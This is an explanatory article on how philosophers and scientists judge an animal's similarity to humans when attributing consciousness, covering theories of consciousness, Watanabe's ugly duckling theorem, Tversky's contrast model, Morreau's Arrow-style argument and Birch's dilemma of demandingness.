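# Judging similarity between human and non-human minds when attributing consciousness

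## What is compared when a species is judged similar to humans?

Animal consciousness is the capacity of non-human animals to have experiences, such as feeling pain, seeing a colour or being afraid. Nobody can observe an animal's experiences directly, and animals cannot describe them. Philosophers, neuroscientists and comparative psychologists (who study how mental abilities differ between species) therefore usually reason from a species' resemblance to humans when they attribute consciousness to it. Their conclusions matter to legislators, who have to decide which animals a welfare law should cover.

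Species resemble humans in some respects and differ from them in others, so judging similarity requires deciding which respects bear on consciousness. It is far from obvious what could justify that decision. Possible justifications include a theory of human consciousness, experiments on what consciousness does, the mechanisms behind behaviour, and shared ancestry.

### Consciousness in the phenomenal sense

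The word "consciousness" has several meanings. An animal is conscious in one sense when it is awake, and in another when it perceives and responds to its surroundings. Almost nobody denies that a wide range of species are conscious in these senses. The dispute about animals is mainly about *phenomenal* consciousness. Mental states are conscious in this sense when they feel some way to whoever has them. Researchers often say that there is "something it is like" to have such a state, a phrase from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats. Tasting a lemon feels like something, but a thermostat presumably feels nothing when it registers a drop in temperature. From here on, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness.

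The philosopher Ned Block contrasted phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness, the availability of a mental representation for reasoning and the rational control of action. The two are distinct, but one may still be evidence of the other. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* compares this to doctors rightly treating fever as a sign of influenza, even though a patient can have either one without the other.

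Whether a species is conscious (the Distribution Question, in the encyclopedia's terms) is a separate question from what its experience is like (the Phenomenological Question). *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Jonathan Birch, 2020) illustrates the difference with bats and bees. Bats find their way by echolocation, a sense most people cannot imagine having, yet bats are mammals and most people readily accept that there is something it is like to be one. Bees use the familiar senses of sight and smell, but their ancestry and the layout of their nervous systems are so distant from ours that researchers seriously dispute whether there is anything it is like to be a bee. Our inability to imagine an experience is therefore a poor reason for denying that it exists. Critics often object to the whole field because experience is private, but that mostly casts doubt on answers to the Phenomenological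 Question. To rule out answers to the Distribution Question as well, a critic has to add that consciousness explains no behaviour except speech.

### Why the comparison starts with adult humans

Adult humans can say what they experience. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux calls verbal report the gold standard of evidence in the science of consciousness, and even people who want to go well beyond it use it as their reference point. Reports can be wrong, and a philosopher can always ask how anyone knows that other people have experiences. But people discuss their experiences in fine detail, and what they say mostly matches their facial expressions and actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an inference to the best explanation. The hypothesis that other people have broadly similar experiences explains the pattern much better than the hypothesis that they are all deluded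 automata. Humans are therefore the *source*, the population that supplies the evidence about consciousness, and the species in question is the *target*.

Report also makes experiments possible. To learn what consciousness involves, researchers need cases in which a person perceives something consciously and cases in which the same person perceives the same thing unconsciously. *Masking* produces the unconscious cases. In backward masking, the experimenter flashes an image very briefly and immediately follows it with another. Participants report no experience of the first image, though their brains have registered it. In an experiment by Travers, Frith and Shea that Birch describes, arrowheads primed participants to respond in the direction the arrows pointed, whether or not a mask had hidden them. Birch uses "masking" for a family of procedures with this effect, including the attentional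 blink, in which people miss a target that appears soon after another one; flash suppression, in which a flashing pattern shown to one eye keeps an image shown to the other eye out of awareness; and tasks that distract people.

All of these procedures depend on report, because experimenters adjust them until participants say they noticed nothing. This seriously limits their use with animals that cannot report, such as bees. Researchers have adapted several of them for macaque monkeys, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness*, but nobody has successfully adapted them for other mammals such as rodents, whose visual system is very different.

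Theorists disagree about what separates conscious from unconscious processing, and four kinds of theory come up repeatedly in the debate about animals.

- *Global workspace theory*, which Bernard Baars, Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, holds that a representation becomes conscious when it enters a mechanism that makes it available to many subsystems at once. The receiving subsystems, such as verbal report and planning, are the workspace's *consumer systems*.
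- *Higher-order theories* hold that a mental state is conscious when its subject represents that very state, for instance by having a thought about it. In Peter Carruthers's version, as Colin Allen summarises it in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, it is enough that the state is available for such a thought.
- *Recurrent processing theory* ties consciousness to feedback in the sensory areas of the brain, where later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones.
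- *Midbrain theories*, such as Bjorn Merker's, place the basis of consciousness in an evolutionarily ancient region beneath the cortex, which integrates the senses and orients the body towards objects.

Which resemblances a biologist looks for depends on which theory of consciousness they accept. Someone who accepts Merker's theory will compare the midbrains of a trout and a human, since both have one, while someone who accepts a higher-order theory will ask whether the trout can represent its own mental states.

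### Four levels of comparison

A species can be compared with humans on at least four levels. *Behaviour* is what the animal does, such as limping or returning to a place where it found food. *Cognitive function* is the jobs that parts of its mind do, such as keeping a stimulus in working memory after it has gone, or combining sight with smell. A part identified by its job is called a *cognitive subsystem*. *Mechanism* is how the job gets done, meaning the processing steps and how they interact. *Anatomy* is the physical structures involved and their arrangement.

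Published lists of evidence are organised differently. Gennaro, in *Consciousness*, sorts the evidence into nonverbal behaviour, communication, learning and problem-solving, and similarity of brain structure. His learning category covers both observable behaviour and the mental function behind it. These are worth separating because a match at one level does not guarantee a match at the next. Humans often learn to avoid something because it hurt, but Birch points out that learned avoidance also occurs in rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain, and in a millimetre-long nematode worm with 302 neurons. He thinks it would be credulous to infer consciousness from the behaviour alone, though he does not rule out that these systems are conscious.

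A species can also resemble humans in function, and possibly in mechanism, despite a plain difference in anatomy. Birds have no neocortex, the part of the mammalian brain that neuroscientists traditionally link to higher cognition. Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to signal whether they had seen a coloured square. The crows learned which signal to use only from a later cue, so they had to keep the square in mind until then. A region called the nidopallium caudolaterale appeared to hold the memory and make it available for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens this to the work of a global workspace.

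The honeybee is a more extreme case of an animal that is close to humans in some ways and distant in others. Its main senses are familiar ones, and a returning forager tells its nestmates where food is through an elaborate dance. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein also make a respectable case that the central complex in the insect brain, like the superior colliculus in the vertebrate midbrain, draws on several senses to model the moving animal in its environment and sends the result to the motor systems. Anatomically, the bee is remote. Birch gives it about one million neurons, against roughly 100 billion for a human, and invertebrates lack even the division into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain that all vertebrate brains share. The central complex can therefore resemble part of our midbrain only in function. Critics of insect consciousness often reply to such functional similarities that an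 engineer could build a robot with the same abilities, and that nobody would think the robot conscious on that account.

An octopus lacks the vertebrate division of the brain as well, but its behaviour and cognition can be compared with a human's in many more ways. Octopuses that hunt hermit crabs carrying stinging anemones approach from different angles and vary their tactics, apparently looking for the attack that results in the fewest stings. Many species roam a large hunting ground and can head straight home after an experimenter has moved them. They also seem to avoid places where they have recently hunted, which suggests both a cognitive map and a working memory. Robyn Crook (2021) let octopuses choose between two chambers, injected some of them with acetic acid in an arm, and then confined these animals to the chamber they had preferred. They developed a lasting aversion to it. A human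 hurt in a room might well do the same, and pain would be the natural explanation. The behaviour alone does not establish whether the octopus's aversion has a similar mechanism.

Whether a species is similar to humans depends on the level at which the two are compared. Chimpanzees are similar to humans at most levels, which is partly why so few researchers doubt that they are conscious. Bees and octopuses are similar at some levels but not others, so the verdict depends on which level the argument uses. Block raises a related worry about beings that match humans in every everyday function but have a very different physical make-up. According to Allen-Hermanson's *Animal Consciousness*, Block holds that because the human case is our starting point, we cannot conceive what grounds we would have for calling such a being conscious. Not everyone shares this intuition, but if it is right, functional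 similarity alone can never be enough to justify attributing consciousness.

### The everyday argument and Allen's complaint

Most people asked why they think their dog is conscious point to its behaviour. It yelps when someone steps on its paw, nurses the injury and avoids heavy boots afterwards. A human who did these things would be in pain, so the dog probably is too. Scientific evidence can extend the argument. All mammals share the same basic brain anatomy, and injured rats respond well to opiates. Monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex show deficits like those of human patients with *blindsight*, who report seeing nothing in part of the visual field but can still guess what is there with better-than-chance accuracy.

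In his older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Animal Consciousness*, Allen called arguments of this general form "inherently weak" because "it is always open to critics to exploit some disanalogy" between animals and humans. He thought evolutionary continuity did not remove this weakness, since only humans can learn to play chess and consciousness might be like chess. A later edition, which Allen wrote with Michael Trestman, keeps the complaint but softens the wording to "inherently limited". The main text of the current version omits the sentence. LSE's *Jonathan Birch updates the Stanford Encyclopedia on "Animal Consciousness"* (2026) dates that version to a substantial revision in January 2026. The entry now describes sceptics who warn against reading too much into similarities, especially of behaviour, because different mechanisms may underlie them.

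Part of the older complaint is too easy to make. Allen's critic argues that the similarities do not *entail* that the animal is conscious, but hardly any inference from evidence entails its conclusion. The stronger point is that critics can always find a difference, since humans differ from every other species in some way, just as defenders can always find a similarity. Allen describes the result as something of an impasse in *Animal Pain*, a short encyclopedia article, and traces it to the lack of any theoretical reason for saying which properties are relevant. The newer warning about mechanisms is narrower and easier to act on, since it concerns a kind of difference that researchers can investigate.

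Similarity to humans can also count against consciousness, because humans do many things unconsciously. Carruthers once argued that all animal behaviour resembles what people do while driving on "autopilot", or what blindsight patients do with stimuli they deny seeing. Dale Jamieson and Marc Bekoff replied that the likeness is poor. They argued that drivers do not remember what they did on autopilot and blindsight patients respond only when an experimenter makes them guess, whereas nothing suggests that animals generally have either limitation. Their reply seems sound, but it too relies on a judgement about which differences matter.

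### Relevance, weight and threshold

Allen's complaint runs together several things that a judgement of similarity has to settle.

*Relevance* concerns which similarities and differences count at all. Nobody thinks a dog's four legs count against its being conscious, but theorists disagree about the absence of a cortex in fish. A group of sceptics about fish pain treat it as decisive, whereas on a midbrain theory it makes no difference to whether fish are conscious. Allen-Hermanson notes that a comparison should include only the relevant properties, but that if we already knew which ones those were, there would be no problem of other minds left to solve.

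*Weight* is how much each relevant similarity counts. In 1998 the philosopher Gary Varner compared seven groups of animals on six conditions relevant to conscious pain, among them nociceptors (nerve cells specialised for detecting harmful stimuli), a central nervous system, and the body's own opioids. Mammals met all six. Earthworms and insects had the opioids, but Varner found firm evidence of nociceptors only in mammals and birds. Judging an earthworm's similarity to humans therefore requires deciding how far its opioids make up for its apparent lack of nociceptors. Allen (2004), in *Animal Pain*, thought it "virtually impossible" to weight such conditions without a guiding theory. He also observed that Varner's table was quickly becoming outdated, since other researchers had reported nociceptors in a marine snail and in frogs, and Varner had marked amphibians and reptiles as lacking them.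 Better data would correct the entries in the table, but it is harder to see how they could supply the weights. Simply counting the shared features would give every feature the same weight.

*Threshold* is how much weighted similarity is enough. Two people could agree on every entry in Varner's table, and on every weight, and still set different thresholds. In his older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen gives the common earthworm as an example of an animal so unlike humans that most people would think it unlikely to be conscious. He adds that there is a grey area because no one can say how much dissimilarity is enough. Gennaro, however, thinks it reasonable to infer that an animal is not conscious if it meets fewer than, "say", two of his four criteria. He does not derive this number from anything, and he stresses that animals can meet the same criterion to very different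 degrees, as an ape and a lizard do in their behaviour. Counting the criteria met therefore requires first deciding how ape-like the lizard's behaviour has to be.

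## Why does counting shared features not settle similarity?

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970) that counting everything two things have in common is useless for judging how similar they are. If every property counts equally, any two things have as many properties in common as any other two, so a chimpanzee would be no more like a human than an oyster is. If he is right, extending the list of four criteria that Gennaro counts to include everything humans and an animal share would not avoid the need to decide which features matter most.

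Goodman concluded that people who call two things similar have already selected some properties and treated some as more important than others. In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport compares luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by destination and owner. They will disagree about which bags are alike, but none of them is mistaken, because they have different purposes.

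### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s, the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a precise version of the claim that counting shared features does not settle similarity. He named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because it seems to make the duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Two yes/no predicates, "is a mammal" and "can fly", are enough to show how the theorem works. They allow four types of animal: mammals that cannot fly (such as humans), mammals that can (bats), non-mammals that can (bees) and non-mammals that cannot (octopuses). Suppose that a property is any way of dividing these types into those that have it and those that lack it. Each type can either have or lack a property, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 properties, including one that every type has (being a mammal or not being one) and one that no type has. If two types share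 a property, both have it, and each of the other two can either have it or lack it. Any two types therefore share exactly 2 × 2 = 4 properties.

Humans and bats share the following four:

- being a mammal
- being a mammal or a flier
- being a mammal or a non-flier
- being a mammal or not being one.

Humans and bees also share four:

- being exactly one of a mammal and a flier
- being a mammal or a flier
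- not being a flying mammal
- being a mammal or not being one.

Adding more predicates does not change the result. With *n* possible types there are 2ⁿ properties, and every pair of different types shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them. Three predicates, for example, give eight types and 256 properties, of which each pair shares 64. The philosopher Blumson adds in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* that each member of a pair also has 2ⁿ⁻² properties that the other lacks. The shared properties are therefore always a third of the properties that at least one of them has. Blumson points out that the problem arises even when the number of properties is finite, although philosophers often blame it on there being infinitely many.

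The property "being exactly one of a mammal and a flier" is surely contrived, but logic alone does not distinguish it from properties such as "mammal" and "flier". A language could have simple words for this property and for "mammal", but none for "flier". Its speakers could define a flier as anything to which exactly one of those two words applies, and flying would look contrived to them. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, put his duckling in the same class as Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. To conclude that a bat is more like a human than a bee is, one has to prefer some properties to others on grounds other than the count.

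### What sets the weights in Tversky's model

Psychologists who study similarity build such preferences into their models. The most influential of these models is the contrast model, which Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, derived from a set of assumptions about how people match features. It gives the similarity of *a* to *b* as

s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A)

Here A and B are the sets of features of *a* and *b*. A∩B contains the features they share, A−B those that only *a* has, and B−A those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how much a set of features contributes, and the non-negative weights θ, α and β set the relative importance of the three sets. If *f* counts features, and the features include every property in Watanabe's sense, then similarity is the same for every pair. The model is useful because *f* can give some features more weight than others, and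 because the comparison starts from a short list of features.

One of Tversky's experiments shows how much the weighting of features matters. He had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among twelve vehicles, and 40 others list the vehicles' features. The raw numbers of common and distinctive features predicted the ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation rose to 0.87 when he gave more weight to features that more people had listed and less weight to shared features that more vehicles had. It reached 0.94 when he estimated the weights from the similarity ratings themselves. Researchers cannot do this last step for consciousness, because they would already have to know which animals are conscious.

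According to Tversky, a feature's weight depends partly on how salient it is, which depends on such things as its intensity and familiarity. The weight also depends on which other objects people are considering. When he asked people which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When he replaced Poland with Norway, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary, because the new list made different groupings stand out.

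Similarity judgments also depend on the task. When one group was asked which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When another group was asked which pair was more different, 70% also chose the two Germanies. Tversky's explanation is that people attend more to common features when they judge similarity and more to distinctive features when they judge difference. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) cites an earlier conclusion, based on such findings, that there is no unique answer to how similar one object is to another.

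Tversky also found that judgments of similarity depend on the direction of the comparison. Of 69 people, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse, and ratings of similarity showed the same asymmetry. He suggests that people focus on the subject of the comparison, so its distinctive features lower the similarity more than the other object's do (α is greater than β). If someone asks how similar a bat is to a human, then, other things being equal, the bat's echolocation will lower the similarity more than its lack of language will. That seems a poor rule for attributing consciousness, because an extra sense is hardly evidence that an animal is not conscious, whereas the lack of something humans have might be.

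Tversky presents his axioms as descriptive, not as rules for judging similarity correctly. He says that people first "extract and compile" a limited list of relevant features from everything they know about an object, and the formula applies only to that list. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of his contrast model, argues that people identify the features by judging what is similar to what. If so, even the list depends on context. A biologist can use the contrast model to state her weights clearly, but she must justify them in some other way.

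### Three invented animals

In this example, which uses invented numbers, researchers have scored three animals from 0 to 1 on how closely they resemble humans in three cognitive subsystems. *Broadcast* is the function of a global workspace. *Emotional evaluation* appraises things as good or bad for the animal. *Self-monitoring* keeps track of the animal's own mental states.

| | Broadcast | Emotional evaluation | Self-monitoring |
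|---|---|---|---|
| Animal A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Animal B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Animal C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the three subsystems have equal weight, animal B is more similar to humans than animal A is, by 0.50 to 0.43. A researcher inclined towards global workspace theory might instead give broadcast a weight of 0.6 and the other two subsystems 0.2 each, which makes A more similar, by 0.58 to 0.42. As long as emotional evaluation and self-monitoring have equal weight, broadcast needs only more than about 0.41 of the total for A to score higher than B, compared with the 0.33 it has when all three are equal.

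Even when every subsystem gets equal weight, the way researchers divide up the mind acts as a hidden weighting. They could have counted broadcast as two subsystems, one that selects information and one that distributes it. Suppose each animal has the same score for both of these as it had for broadcast. With four equally weighted subsystems, A is now ahead by 0.53 to 0.45. The animals haven't changed, but broadcast now has half of the total weight instead of a third. Checklists have the same problem. A checklist with separate entries for the body's own opioids and for the effects of opioid drugs gives opioids twice the weight they would have in a list that merged the two.

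### Arrow's theorem and overall similarity

Michael Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, argued that no method of combining the scores is good enough. He first considered methods without weights. One such method counts a candidate as more similar overall if it is ahead in most respects. Suppose that Alfie, Bozo and Coco resemble you to different degrees in three respects. From most to least similar, the order is Alfie, Bozo, Coco in the first respect, Bozo, Coco, Alfie in the second, and Coco, Alfie, Bozo in the third. Alfie is ahead of Bozo in two of the three respects, Bozo is ahead of Coco in two, and Coco is ahead of Alfie in two, so the method gives no consistent ranking of overall similarity.

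Another way is to rank the respects in which minds can be similar by importance and use the less important ones only to break ties. This avoids circular rankings, but the slightest advantage in the most important respect then outweighs any number of large disadvantages in the others.

Morreau's general argument adapts a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, Arrow was asking which procedures could turn the preferences of individual people into a collective ordering of the options. Morreau replaced the people with respects of similarity and the collective ordering with overall similarity. Applied to animals, the conditions on an acceptable method are roughly these:

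- *Unrestricted domain.* The method yields a consistent overall ranking whatever the rankings in the separate respects may be.
- *Dominance.* If one animal is at least as similar to humans as another in every respect, it is at least as similar overall.
- *Independence.* How two animals compare overall depends only on how those two compare in each respect, and not on any other animal.
- *No dictator.* There is no single respect such that an animal that is ahead in it is always at least as similar overall.

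If there are at least three animals to rank, no method satisfies all four conditions.

One could avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions, and ordinary judgements of similarity do seem to violate independence. Whether people judged Sweden or Hungary to be more like Austria depended on whether Norway or Poland was also on the list. But it would be absurd if the case for consciousness in crows, compared with octopuses, depended on whether someone had added a trout to the study. Giving up the ban on dictators is more promising. Morreau objects to dictators because a single respect should not control *overall* similarity, but attributing consciousness doesn't require overall similarity. If global workspace theory is correct, similarity in broadcast ought to settle whether an animal is conscious, however different it is in other respects. The theorem gives no reason to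 pick broadcast over emotional evaluation, so anyone who picks it needs a separate argument.

The theorem also assumes that each respect gives only a ranking. Morreau extends it to respects measured on an interval scale, like the Celsius scale, whose unit and zero point are arbitrary. On such scales, we can say that A's lead over B in broadcast is five times B's lead over C, but we can't compare a gap in broadcast with a gap in emotional evaluation, because each scale has its own unit. In the invented example, B's total beats A's by 1.5 to 1.3. If the researchers had used a scale for broadcast that ran from 0 to 2, every animal's broadcast score would have doubled, and A would have led by 2.1 to 1.8. Morreau leaves it open whether scales with a fixed zero point, like those for mass, would avoid the problem.

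Kroedel and Huber, in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, reply that the theorem loses its force once similarities have numerical values that can be added across respects. A weighted sum then satisfies close analogues of all four conditions. In their example, Alice has published one book and forty articles, Brenda has forty articles and no book, and Charlotte has one book and no articles. If a book is worth more than two articles but fewer than forty, Brenda's record is more like Alice's than Charlotte's is. If Alice and Brenda had only two articles each, Charlotte's record would be closer to Alice's. Charlotte matches Alice in books and Brenda matches her in articles in both cases, so the rankings are the same and only the numerical values distinguish them.

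This reply seems right about the mathematics, but it requires a rate of exchange between respects of similarity, and Morreau doubts that there usually is one. If someone who resembles you gains a little weight, how much closer to your temperature would he have to get to make up for it? Morreau does not believe there is even a rough answer. Kroedel and Huber think there is one, though a vague one. They argue that cooling by one degree clearly would not make up for gaining a hundred kilograms, but might make up for gaining one.

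Their examples are persuasive, but perhaps only because we know how much people normally vary in weight and temperature, and so can tell a big difference from a small one. If we knew how much animals vary in broadcast and in emotional evaluation, we would have a common unit for comparing differences in the two. But equally unusual differences might not be equally relevant to consciousness. To judge their relevance, we would need to know what matters for consciousness, just as the hiring department can judge how much a book should count because it knows what it wants from a colleague.

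### What survives without weights

Some animals can be compared without deciding how much weight each subsystem gets. In the invented example, animal C scores lower than A in all three subsystems (0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 against 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2), and lower than B in all three as well. C is therefore less similar to humans than either of them on any weighting that gives each subsystem some positive weight. This follows from the rankings alone. When one animal is ahead of another in every respect, it *dominates* the other. Anyone who thinks that C is similar enough to humans to be conscious has to accept that A and B are too, though dominance does not determine how much similarity is enough.

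Dominance, however, leaves many pairs undecided, including A and B. Morreau gives the example of a man who is your spitting image, except that he grew up in a travelling circus. He does not dominate even a rival who is far less like you in every other respect, as long as the rival's origins are slightly more like yours. If scores were independent of each other, one of two animals would dominate the other in a quarter of cases with three respects, but in only one case in 512 with ten. Real scores are probably correlated to some extent, so dominance should be more common than that, but a longer list still makes it rarer.

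Dividing the subsystems more finely can even stop one animal from dominating another. Suppose the researchers split emotional evaluation into the evaluation of bodily harm and the evaluation of other animals. Animal A scores 0.1 for harm and 0.5 for other animals, which averages to its old score of 0.3. Animal C scores 0.4 and 0, which averages to 0.2. A no longer dominates C, because C now scores higher on harm. If the evaluation of harm has a weight of 0.7 and the other three subsystems 0.1 each, C is more similar to humans than A is, with a score of 0.31 against 0.22. Someone interested mainly in pain might well choose weights like these. Animal B could still dominate C, for instance if it scored 0.9 for both kinds of evaluation.

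If every property in Watanabe's sense counts as a respect, no animal dominates any other, because for any two types of animal, humans share a property with each that they don't share with the other. For octopuses, one such property is "being either a human or an octopus". Judging by dominance doesn't require weighting the respects, but it still requires a judgement about which respects are relevant and how finely to divide them.

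### Do only natural properties count?

Few people would accept "being either a human or an octopus" as a way for two things to be similar. W. V. Quine and David Lewis offered accounts of why only some properties count. Quine (1969) suggested that we expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue because green emeralds form a kind and grue ones do not. He also suspected that a predicate and its negation never both pick out kinds. For example, mammals may be a kind, but non-mammals, which include bees and teapots, are not. This restriction would rule out many of the properties that the ugly duckling theorem needs. But Quine was uneasy about his answer because he thought that a general notion of similarity, or of kind, had a "dubious scientific standing".

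Lewis distinguished a few natural properties from the vast number of others, and he looked to physics for the most fundamental ones, such as mass and charge. Blumson objects that these are not the respects in which ordinary large objects resemble one another. A human, a bee and a teapot all consist of the same sorts of particles, so sharing those particles does not make the human more similar to the bee than to the teapot.

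Finding a general rule for which properties to exclude is also difficult. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted properties formed with "and" but rejected those formed with "or". Suppose an animal has two genuine properties, being warm-blooded and being furry. On Armstrong's view, being warm-blooded and furry is then also a genuine property. But "warm-blooded" is logically equivalent to "warm-blooded, or warm-blooded and furry", which combines two genuine properties with "or". The only way to avoid breaking the rule is to say that being warm-blooded and being warm-blooded and furry are the same property. The same argument applies to being furry, so all three are one property. Blumson, who takes this argument from John Bacon, concludes that each thing would have at most one property, and that different things would have none in common. Everything would again be equally similar to everything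 else, this time to degree zero.

Blumson keeps all the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are. A list of permitted properties is then a special case in which every weight is either one or zero. He leaves open whether the weights are objective degrees of naturalness, as Lewis thought, or subjective degrees of importance, as Goodman thought. Lewis held that there is no determinate fact about overall similarity outside a context. Guigon (2014), in *Overall Similarity, Natural Properties, and Paraphrases*, argues that Lewis's degrees of naturalness, together with his belief that other possible worlds are as real as ours, commit him to a determinate fact that doesn't depend on context.

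Even an agreed scale of naturalness would not help much with animals, because a property can be natural without having anything to do with consciousness. Having a four-chambered heart, for example, is a natural biological property that birds share with us. Broadcast, emotional evaluation and self-monitoring might all be equally natural, in which case the scale would not make animals A and B easier to compare. Naturalness would be more useful if consciousness were itself a natural kind, since researchers could then look for the properties that go with it.

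### A theory of consciousness or a standard of relevance?

These results rely on no premise about consciousness and hold equally for dice, bookbindings and job candidates, so they cannot show that comparing animals with humans requires a theory of consciousness. They do show that the comparison requires some standard of relevance that the shared features do not supply. Heit, in *Features of Similarity and Category-Based Induction*, applies Tversky's model to inferences from one category to another, including cases in which it matters what property people are inferring. Someone who wonders whether a food that poisons dogs will also poison wolves should compare their digestion and ignore the fact that dogs are tame, which she can do without a complete theory of poisoning.

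The standard for weighing features cannot be arbitrary, though. Morreau allows that people may sometimes choose how to weigh features against one another to suit themselves. Car enthusiasts, for instance, can decide how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as the one James Dean wrecked. A legislature can likewise decide how many criteria an animal must meet before a welfare law covers it, but its decision will not make the animal conscious. If it is a matter of fact whether octopuses feel pain, the weights have to reflect how the features actually bear on pain. Carruthers denies that any such similarity metric exists for consciousness, but his denial needs an argument beyond the formal results.

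Even a rough standard can decide some cases. In the invented example, animal A is more similar to humans than B whenever broadcast has at least 0.55 of the total weight, however the rest is divided. B is more similar whenever broadcast has less than a sixth of the weight. Researchers who could show that broadcast outweighs everything else combined by a modest margin could therefore rank the two animals without knowing the relative importance of emotional evaluation and self-monitoring.

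Researchers may not need to add up similarities. Morreau points out that if a man jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, you may conclude that he is drunk without working out how closely he resembles other drunks. You explain the jump using a rough idea of how people behave and what alcohol does to them. This falls far short of a theory of intoxication, but it is enough to see why the jump is relevant and his hairstyle isn't. An octopus's aversion to the chamber where it was injured might be evidence of pain in the same way, if researchers knew enough about the role pain plays when humans learn to avoid a place.

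## Can a theory of human consciousness say which systems matter?

We could use a well-confirmed theory of consciousness to judge which shared features are relevant, which we can't do from a list of those features alone. Birch uses the term *theory-heavy* for the strategy of first developing a complete theory of consciousness in humans and then applying it to the animals in dispute. Daniel Dennett recommended this strategy in 1995, arguing that human consciousness is the only kind that nobody qualifies with a "maybe" or a "probably".

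No theory of human consciousness exists yet. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025) point out in *The exploration of consciousness in insects* that researchers do not agree on which combination of cognition and neural function produces consciousness, even in humans. That may change, but Birch argues that even a correct theory of human consciousness would not settle the disputes about animals.

### Two readings of global workspace theory

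Birch's main example is global workspace theory. In humans, the workspace integrates representations from perception, emotion and memory, and makes them available to systems for reasoning, decision-making, planning and report. The evidence for the theory comes from brain imaging during masking and the attentional blink. Philosophers still argue about whether some conscious states never enter the workspace, since people could not report such states. Birch sets that argument aside and supposes that, in adults who can report their experiences, a state is conscious if and only if it is in the workspace.

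On what Birch calls the *cautious interpretation*, a theory of human consciousness describes only how conscious states differ from unconscious ones in healthy adult humans. It has no implications for rats, infants or patients with disorders of consciousness. Birch thinks this is the most natural reading. It also stays closest to the evidence, all of which comes from people who can report their experiences.

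A theory-heavy approach depends on the *ambitious interpretation*, on which entering a global workspace makes a representation conscious in any system that has one. Finding a global workspace in a rat would then be evidence that the rat is conscious. A theorist who wants to avoid conclusions about machines can restrict the claim to the brains of living organisms, but Birch notes that this does not solve the problem with animals.

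### Removing the consumer systems

No other animal has exactly the human workspace, so someone has to decide how much of it is enough for consciousness. Birch, who credits the point to Carruthers, asks what happens if we take consumer systems away.

Suppose a subject first loses verbal report. The workspace still supplies planning, reasoning and the understanding of other people, and it would be surprising if losing speech alone ended experience. Next, the subject loses the ability to work out what others believe and want. Sights, sounds and emotions still come together and inform the subject's plans. Then the subject loses planning too, and the integrated information guides only what the subject does next. The broadcast becomes less global with each step, but no step is an obvious place for consciousness to stop. It presumably has to stop somewhere, because if any broadcast network were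 enough, whatever its sources and receivers, very simple robots would be conscious. Yet Birch also sees no reason to require the full set of human systems, including those for language, social life and thinking about norms.

Some patients with brain injuries can help show which systems matter. De Weerd (2024), in *A credence-based theory-heavy approach to non-human consciousness*, imagines someone with a severe brain injury who lacks parts of the human mechanism but still reports everything we would expect from a conscious person. The missing parts would then probably be unnecessary for consciousness. But researchers could not just test the consumer systems one by one and add up the results. A patient who cannot plan and a patient who cannot understand other minds might both be conscious because each still has the system the other has lost.

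The larger limitation is that this test works only in patients who can still report their experiences. Three consumer systems, each present or absent, give eight combinations, four of which include report. Patients like de Weerd's can tell us about those four, but animals cannot give verbal reports, so they all belong to the other four. A patient who temporarily lost her speech and described the episode afterwards would give some evidence about those, but only for experiences she could remember. To go further, researchers have to assume that report makes no difference to whether the remaining systems suffice for consciousness. This is plausible, since talking about a pain does not seem to be what makes it hurt, but it is not part of global workspace theory.

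Birch concludes that the ambitious interpretation is circular. To find out which parts of the human workspace are dispensable, we would first need to know which animals and which brain-damaged people are conscious, but that is what we were supposed to use the theory to determine. Carruthers concludes, more radically, that there is nothing to discover about consciousness in other animals.

There may be ways out of the circle. In *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* (2020), Birch argues that consciousness may turn out to depend on a core broadcast mechanism that a wide range of animals definitely share. If so, biologists could discover the core's boundary rather than having to choose it. *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* instead proposes defining the workspace by capacities that humans and animals have in common. Scientists would identify these capacities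 through the connections that introspection reveals between our concepts of experience and our concepts of what experience does. Animals would certainly have a workspace defined this way. But the people who introspect have the whole human set of consumer systems, so it is hard to see how introspection could reveal that the shared ones are enough without the rest.

### The dilemma of demandingness

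Birch thinks that other theories face a version of the same difficulty, which he calls the *dilemma of demandingness*. There is good evidence that having a healthy human brain with an intact workspace suffices for consciousness, but no other animal meets this demanding condition. A theorist can choose a less demanding condition that other animals meet, but the humans who meet only that condition cannot report their experiences, so the evidence that it suffices is bound to be poorer.

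His example of an undemanding condition comes from Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), which argues that a working midbrain is enough for experience, even without a cortex. Barron and Klein relied on this idea when they compared the insect brain with the midbrain in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). They argued that an integrated representation of the world from the animal's own perspective is sufficient for experience. Their argument is only as strong as the evidence that a midbrain is enough for experience in humans.

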